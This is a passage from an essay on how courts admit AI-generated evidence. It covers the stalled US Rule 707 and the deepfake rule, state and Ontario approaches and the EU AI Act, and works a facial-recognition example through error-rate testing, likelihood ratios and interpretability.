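Rule 707 has to get through several committees, and it has moved further from adoption since the public comments. The evidence committee began studying AI in 2023. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department voting against. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting of all federal court rules, agreed to publish it. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback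 on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that even then Furman said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved".

The comment period closed in February 2026. The rule could have gone to final approval next, but on 7 May the committee decided not to advance it. Its members agreed that the redraft was different enough to need a new round of public comments, but they did not ask for one yet. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested that experts on AI and law examine the text first.

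This will delay any rule. Furman told the committee that even a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect until 1 December 2028. A year's delay would move that to December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimates a wait of more than three years. By then, many of the AI systems that the experts discussed will probably be obsolete, so a rule that names particular technologies would quickly become outdated.

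The committee scheduled its meeting with the experts for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. It planned to hear from litigators as well as technical specialists. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents companies and their lawyers, describes the meeting in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a chance to evaluate whether the AI rules are necessary at all.

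No decision from the October meeting appears to have been reported by early December. The committee's account may be published with the papers for the Standing Committee's meeting on 5 January 2027, as its 2025 report on the autumn meeting was. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It lists concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin writes in an abstract that the proposed federal rule "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the August 2025 text, but the committee unanimously agreed in May to keep discussing the redraft.

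### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

The committee is also holding back a rule on deepfakes. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than usual, and a witness who merely recognises the people in a video would not normally meet it. Shapiro asked how anyone could make the first showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra, the committee's reporter, replied that there might be other signs, such as the device a file came from. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned about the challenge deepfakes pose for courts. But only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered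 the judiciary's survey had dealt with a deepfake claim, so the committee wants a text ready without adopting it yet.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Bellin proposes closing the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, without a special test for AI reliability. The shopkeeper then could not tell the jury what ChatGPT had concluded, just as he could not repeat what a neighbour had told him about the robber. Bellin thinks the many exceptions in hearsay law would work surprisingly well for deciding which AI statements to admit.

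One advantage of the proposal is that judges already apply hearsay rules every day. Another is that it would exclude the evidence unless the party offering it showed that an exception applied. But the exceptions were written for statements by people, and some could let in unreliable output. For example, courts generally admit routine business records unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Under that exception, a subpostmaster in an American court might have had to prove what was wrong with Horizon, much as subpostmasters did in England.

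### US states

Most criminal trials take place in state courts, so state rules matter more to most defendants, and states don't have to wait for the federal committee to act. Bellin writes that the states have been unable to agree on a solution. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence put the federal draft of Rule 707 on its agenda for December 2025 (*Agenda*, 2025). States often copy the federal rules, so a long federal delay could delay state rules too.

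Louisiana was early to adopt a rule, and since August 2025 its civil procedure code has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The requirement could deter someone from submitting a deepfake like the one in *Mendones*, but it does little to address a genuine AI output that is wrong.

In other states, defendants mostly depend on individual rulings, such as *Weber* in New York and the decision in Arteaga's case in New Jersey. These rulings can help defendants sooner than a federal rule could, but they differ from state to state and prosecutors don't always comply, so lawyers have a hard time knowing what to expect.

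### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's proposal covers both unreliable AI output and deepfakes, though only in civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules from a committee chaired by Peter Lauwers, a judge on the province's Court of Appeal. The committee substantially changed them after consulting lawyers and sent them to the attorney general. Lauwers expected the revised text to appear in November 2026.

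When a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the judge could require that party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. The proposed rules emphasize two kinds of bias: unrepresentative samples and discrimination that Ontario's human rights code forbids. Unlike Rule 707, this part of the proposal seems to apply whether or not an expert presents the evidence.

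The committee found prompts a difficult issue. Lauwers gives the example that asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. But a lawyer's prompts can reveal the strategy for a case, and they may be protected by the confidentiality of legal advice.

The draft therefore doesn't give the other side an automatic right to see prompts. A party can keep them secret, but the judge may then refuse to admit the evidence. This is a reasonable compromise, because a party that wants to protect its strategy can choose not to use the output. But prompts that a lawyer tried and discarded might stay hidden unless the judge asks for those too. The list in Rule 707's note doesn't mention prompts, although a judge could ask about them when considering the input or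 whether anyone can reproduce the result.

For deepfakes, courts in Ontario would presume that evidence is inadmissible once they find that AI generated it and nobody disclosed this. The American draft would shift the burden earlier, once the opposing party has presented enough evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is probably authentic.

### The EU AI Act

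European lawmakers have concentrated on regulating AI systems rather than what evidence a judge may admit. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if police or prosecutors use it to evaluate the reliability of evidence, or if it helps judges research and interpret the facts and the law. Developers of high-risk systems must control the quality of the training data, document how the systems work, and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight.

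The Act also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, solely because of a face match from recorded footage. This rule resembles Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams and would apply long before a trial.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Even then, national law will determine whether a court may admit an AI system's output. The Act could make that decision easier, because the developer would have to keep the kind of records that Cybercheck lacked. If the developer sells the same system in the United States, a defence lawyer there could ask for those records too.

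## What should an AI output have to show before it counts as proof?

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for AI evidence, so a judge would still have to decide how much testing is enough. In a hypothetical case, a man robs a petrol station at night, and the camera above the till records his blurred face. Police run a facial recognition search on booking photos and pick one suspect from the candidate list. An officer then loads the camera still and the suspect's booking photo into another AI program, which outputs "same person: 98%". At trial, the prosecutor calls the officer to tell the jury about this result.

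### What the officer can't answer

Some police witnesses have known how to run a facial recognition program but not how it works, according to testimony the ACLU gave the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026. In Robert Williams's suit, a crime analyst testifying for the Detroit police did not know which algorithms the department's software used. Asked about the number beneath each photo, the analyst replied, "I'm going to assume it's this confidence thing". The analyst in Willie Lynch's case had seen a star rating but did not know how many stars were possible.

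Somebody else therefore has to explain what the 98% means. It may be a similarity score, which is not a probability. Or it may be an accuracy figure for the program as a whole, in which case the judge needs to know how the developer calculated it. ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots with street microphones, is advertised as 97% accurate, but the ACLU points out that the company counts an alert as correct unless a police customer reports a mistake. Chicago's inspector general found that 90.9% of alerts there led police to no sign of a gun-related incident. Counting complaints can't measure the error rate, and the 90.9% isn't the error rate either, because some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no trace.

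Even a properly measured accuracy figure may come from the wrong kind of test. A program may be excellent at telling random strangers apart because most strangers look different, but the face search picked the defendant because he resembles the robber. The judge needs to know how often the program reports "same person" for two different people whom a search has ranked as lookalikes.

The test images should also resemble the petrol station still. Some relevant features are easy to measure. *Peepers & Pixels*, for example, measures a face's resolution by counting the pixels between the centres of the eyes. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that police measure image quality in real cases, so they know how accurate the software is on images of that quality. A judge shouldn't assume that a worse picture makes a false match more likely, since the effect depends on the program and on what is wrong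 with the picture.

Who did the testing also matters. A developer has a commercial interest in the result and can choose which studies to publish. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor, told the committee that some developers refuse to sell independent researchers a licence to test their programs, or demand a veto over publication. The published studies may then all be favourable because developers blocked the others.

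The tests must cover the software version and settings that the officer used. The ACLU never learned which version Detroit had used in Williams's case, although the department designated five witnesses to answer questions about its facial recognition. Without knowing the version, nobody could tell which test results applied to the search.

Finally, the defence should be able to repeat the run. In June 2026, New Jersey's highest court set out part of what this requires. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that prosecutors must identify the facial recognition tools police used and disclose how police used them, even if the search won't be part of the trial. The justices added that a defendant will need at least this much in most cases. But they rejected automatic use of the thirteen-item list from Francisco Arteaga's case, and put off deciding whether Miles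 could have the source code until he showed why he needed it.

The records in Miles's case were poor. He is charged with a 2021 murder, and prosecutors had produced results from two facial recognition searches. One ranked him eighth of ten candidates, while the other returned five different photos of him as its top five results. The state police had no record of any request, and it was unclear where the results had come from. An expert would need the images and settings to work out why the two lists were so different.

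If prosecutors can't answer these questions about the still from the petrol station, the judge should exclude the result, even if an expert presents it instead of the officer. In *State v. Archambault* (2024), a Minnesota judge excluded facial recognition results that prosecutors had offered through expert testimony. In *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, Rege is more favourable to the technology and considers it scientifically mature. But Rege, who was an expert witness at a hearing on the subject in Ramsey County, Minnesota, recommends it as an investigative tool and "not as a smoking gun".

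### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that testers give the program *n* pairs of photos, each showing two different people, and it never reports a match. Its false match rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this clean record, set the chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

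The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred tests without an error support an upper limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. To support a limit of one error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 such tests (2,995 by the exact formula). The 95% means that a program with a true error rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test, not that the program is 95% likely to be right about the robber.

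A few errors don't rule out the same limit, but they raise the number of tests needed to support it:

| False matches found | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Tests needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |

Even a program with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 tests, so testers should plan to run more than the minimum number. If the developer changes the program after an error, the testers need new pairs of photos, because the developer may have fixed only the mistakes it already knew about.

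Testing a program on easy pairs gives little evidence of how it will do on hard ones. Suppose that 2,900 of the 3,000 pairs are sharp passport photos and only 100 involve blurred stills. If the program makes no errors, the upper limit on its false match rate for blurred stills is 3%, not 0.1%. Pairs that show the same person don't count towards the false match rate, since the program can't make a false match on them.

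A less obvious problem is that the tests may not be independent. Testers can make 3,003 pairs from photos of just 78 people, but each person then appears in 77 pairs, so one man whom the program often confuses with others can affect many results. A group of 78 may also not contain any of his lookalikes. Testers could also take 30 frames from each of 100 videos. If all the frames from a video succeed or fail together, the 3,000 frames provide only 100 independent results, and the limit is again 3%.

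Whether the false match rate is 3% or 0.1% could decide the case. Suppose the program recognises the right man in 90% of comparable stills. With a false match rate of 3%, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.03, or 30. With a rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 900. If the other evidence leaves the defendant and 100 other men equally likely to be the robber, a match makes it 23% likely that he is the robber at the 3% rate and 90% likely at the 0.1% rate. Even at 90%, there is a one in ten chance that police have the wrong man, so a well-tested match would still need support from other evidence, as some places already require for an arrest.

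### Does anyone have to understand the system?

These tests treat the program as a black box, checking its answers without examining how it reached them. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke University, argue that this isn't good enough in criminal cases. They want courts to presume in favour of interpretable AI, whose workings people can understand, and to make the government justify any exception.

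An explanation added afterwards wouldn't be enough, because it may not describe what the system did. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a program that predicts whether somebody will be arrested again. The program uses age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second program could imitate its predictions fairly well by using race. Anyone who took the second program as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first used race. Similarly, a picture highlighting a robber's nose might not show what a facial recognition program had compared.

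Garrett and Rudin claim that interpretable systems need not be less accurate. For data that fits in a table, such as a person's age and number of convictions, they report that most modern methods perform about equally well, including very simple ones. They accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, but say that some can be interpretable. They cite a 2019 study of a network that identified bird species as accurately as ordinary networks did and showed which parts of the picture it had relied on, such as a woodpecker's red cap. Rudin was still arguing against black boxes in August 2026, in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*.

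Babic and Cohen (2023) also distrust explanations added afterwards, but they think interpretable systems involve real trade-offs in performance. Whether such systems would perform worse on blurred faces is an open question. The bird study may not apply to faces, because a birdwatcher can list the marks that distinguish one woodpecker from another, whereas people often can't say how they recognise a face.

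Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, take the opposite view to Garrett and Rudin. They argue that an expert can be justified in believing a face comparison that nobody can explain if there are good grounds for thinking the method reliable. Some of them work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and the procedure they describe would replace the officer's 98% with a likelihood ratio:

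1. The expert records the conditions of the still, such as its resolution, lighting and the angle of the face.
2. The expert collects pairs of photos taken in similar conditions, some of the same person and some of different people.
3. The software scores every pair.
4. The expert compares how often each group produces a score like the one in the case.

With invented figures, the results for a score of 98 might look like this:

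| | Blurred stills | Sharp photos |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs scoring 97 to 99 | 40 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Different-person pairs scoring 97 to 99 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 0.5 |

A score of 98 supports a match if the pictures are blurred but counts slightly against a match if they are sharp, because sharp photos of the same person nearly always score above 99. An expert who chose the wrong test images could therefore say that a score supports a match when it counts against one, or the reverse.

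Durán and colleagues don't think accuracy is enough either. They discuss a 2016 study whose program supposedly told criminals from other people by their faces with about 90% accuracy. The criminals' photos came from the police and the others from the web, so the program may have learned to tell the two sources apart. They therefore also ask whether there is any scientific reason to expect the data to contain the answer, and whether other scientists have examined the method. Faces help identify people, but there is no good reason to think they reveal criminality.

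They expect judges and jurors to rely mainly on signs they can assess, such as peer review and an expert's certification. That seems too trusting. Cybercheck's founder told a court that a university had reviewed his software, but the university denied it. In earlier experiments, an examiner's experience also swayed jurors more than tests of the method did.

The DNA record partly supports both sides. Garrett and Rudin mention that the FBI's statistics for DNA matches contained simple mathematical errors for more than fifteen years, which outsiders couldn't detect because the bureau had not published the figures. This is a strong argument for disclosure, but people could have understood the calculation. In MIX13, most laboratories included an innocent man using a statistic any analyst could work out by hand. An understandable method can still be bad, and in this case testing on known samples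 exposed the problem.

The facial recognition cases show the weakness of relying on validation alone. Algorithms that made very few mistakes on mugshots were little help when police gave them an image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, as they did in Christopher Gatlin's case. An interpretable system might have shown the detective that it had compared mainly the eyes and forehead. But it might also have made the error more convincing by pointing to features the two men shared. Courts should therefore insist on testing in conditions like those of the case, whether or not anyone can explain the system. If an interpretable system does as well in those tests as one that can't be explained, it is the better choice, because the defence has a chance of noticing its errors in a particular case.

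Some people would exclude an unexplained result however good the tests were. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, an interview study, three participants considered whether opaque systems raised constitutional problems. Two were concerned but did not think courts would exclude the evidence. The third wanted it excluded unless people could understand the system's design, because "the law depends on reason, not on assumptions". A low error rate can't fully answer this objection, since a defendant may also want to know why the program picked him.

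### Where the comparison with DNA fails

DNA statistics have a basis in population genetics that a face score lacks. Suppose one person in ten has the suspect's pair of alleles at each of nine locations. If the locations are independent, an analyst can multiply the nine figures to get a random match probability of one in a billion. The analyst can roughly estimate how common the alleles are from a sample of a few hundred people, and does not have to compare a billion pairs of people.

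Nobody can do this with the numbers in a face template, because they don't stand for separate features with known frequencies in the population, and facial features are not independent of one another. The only way to learn how often strangers reach a given score is to count. By the rule of three, a claim of one false match in a billion would need about three billion independent tests without an error. The same applies to a chatbot's conclusion that a suspect wrote a message, and it may also be unclear which other writers to test.

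Face recognition software has to be tested under many more conditions than DNA analysis, because a person's photo changes with age, lighting and expression, while their DNA profile stays practically the same. DNA analysis also needs testing, because genetic theory can't predict laboratory mistakes or determine how software should model a mixture of several people's DNA.

A correct face match can prove more than a correct DNA match in one respect, though. If the camera recorded the robbery and the robber's face is the defendant's, he committed it. He might have left his DNA on the counter when he bought petrol the day before.

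### Keeping the case away from the examiner

A human examiner will probably check the program's result before trial. If she already knows that the result was 98% and that police have arrested the man, her agreement adds little evidence. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, a "same person" label made people more likely to accept a false match.

A laboratory can control what the examiner learns and when. She first writes down the features she can make out in the blurry still, before a photo of the defendant can influence what she sees. A colleague then gives her the defendant's photo among photos of other men who resemble the robber, without telling her which man police suspect. She records her conclusion before seeing the program's result or the rest of the file. Her opinion wouldn't be fully independent, because the resemblance that misled the software could mislead her too,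 but this procedure would remove the pressure to agree with the program.

AI systems may need the same protection. An officer who asks a chatbot whether "the suspect, who has two robbery convictions," is the man in the still has given it information unrelated to his face. A neutral procedure would use the same wording each time and show it several unlabelled photos in random order. The log should include the original images and any edited copies, the prompts, the version and settings, and every result, including the ones police didn't use.

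With the log and access to the program, a defence expert could repeat the run and also compare the petrol station still with photos of 50 other men whom the face search ranked highly. If 15 of them also scored 98 or more, the jury would understand that result without any instruction about error rates. A judge's general warning that machines make mistakes would be a poor substitute for this test. The test would also often be more useful than the source code, and the developer could allow it without revealing a trade secret.

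### Cost, delay and evidence for the defence

Strict standards would be expensive. Stephen Herman, a Louisiana trial lawyer, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that Rule 707 could make parties pay for experts the jury would never hear. He was particularly worried about small cases, in which people often have no lawyer, and about routine data such as a lorry's GPS record or the output of a hospital monitor. He is right that courts shouldn't demand 3,000 tests before admitting a GPS record that nobody disputes. But it is fair to ask a state that wants to identify a robber with AI to pay for the tests. One public laboratory could also test each version of a program for every court, so that each court would only have to check the conditions of its own case.

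Delay can hurt the defendant the rules are meant to protect, as Arteaga's long wait in jail showed. Courts could set an early deadline for the records and exclude the output if prosecutors miss it. But prosecutors who used the search only as a lead don't plan to offer its output, so the threat of exclusion would give them little reason to hurry. In those cases, a judge would have to consider excluding the witness identification that followed the search.

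Strict rules could also exclude AI evidence that helps the accused. *When algorithms testify* supports admitting AI-assisted DNA analysis partly because it can help innocent people. In the California drug case, for example, the defendant relied on DNA software. Suppose the petrol station defendant finds a well-tested program that gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of another man on the candidate list. That wouldn't be enough to convict the other man, but it could reasonably make a juror doubt the case against the defendant.

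A rule allowing at most one error in 1,000 might exclude this result. A better rule would require both sides to show an error rate measured in similar conditions, and to claim no more than that rate supports. The defendant would need access to the public laboratory's test results, because he probably couldn't afford his own tests.

A judge deciding whether to exclude a program's output should also consider what the jury would hear instead. The officer may offer his own opinion that the two faces match, and probably nobody has measured how often he is wrong. Courts should therefore examine human comparisons more carefully too. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, the state's highest court ordered a full hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence in June 2026, holding that a century of acceptance by judges was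 not enough.
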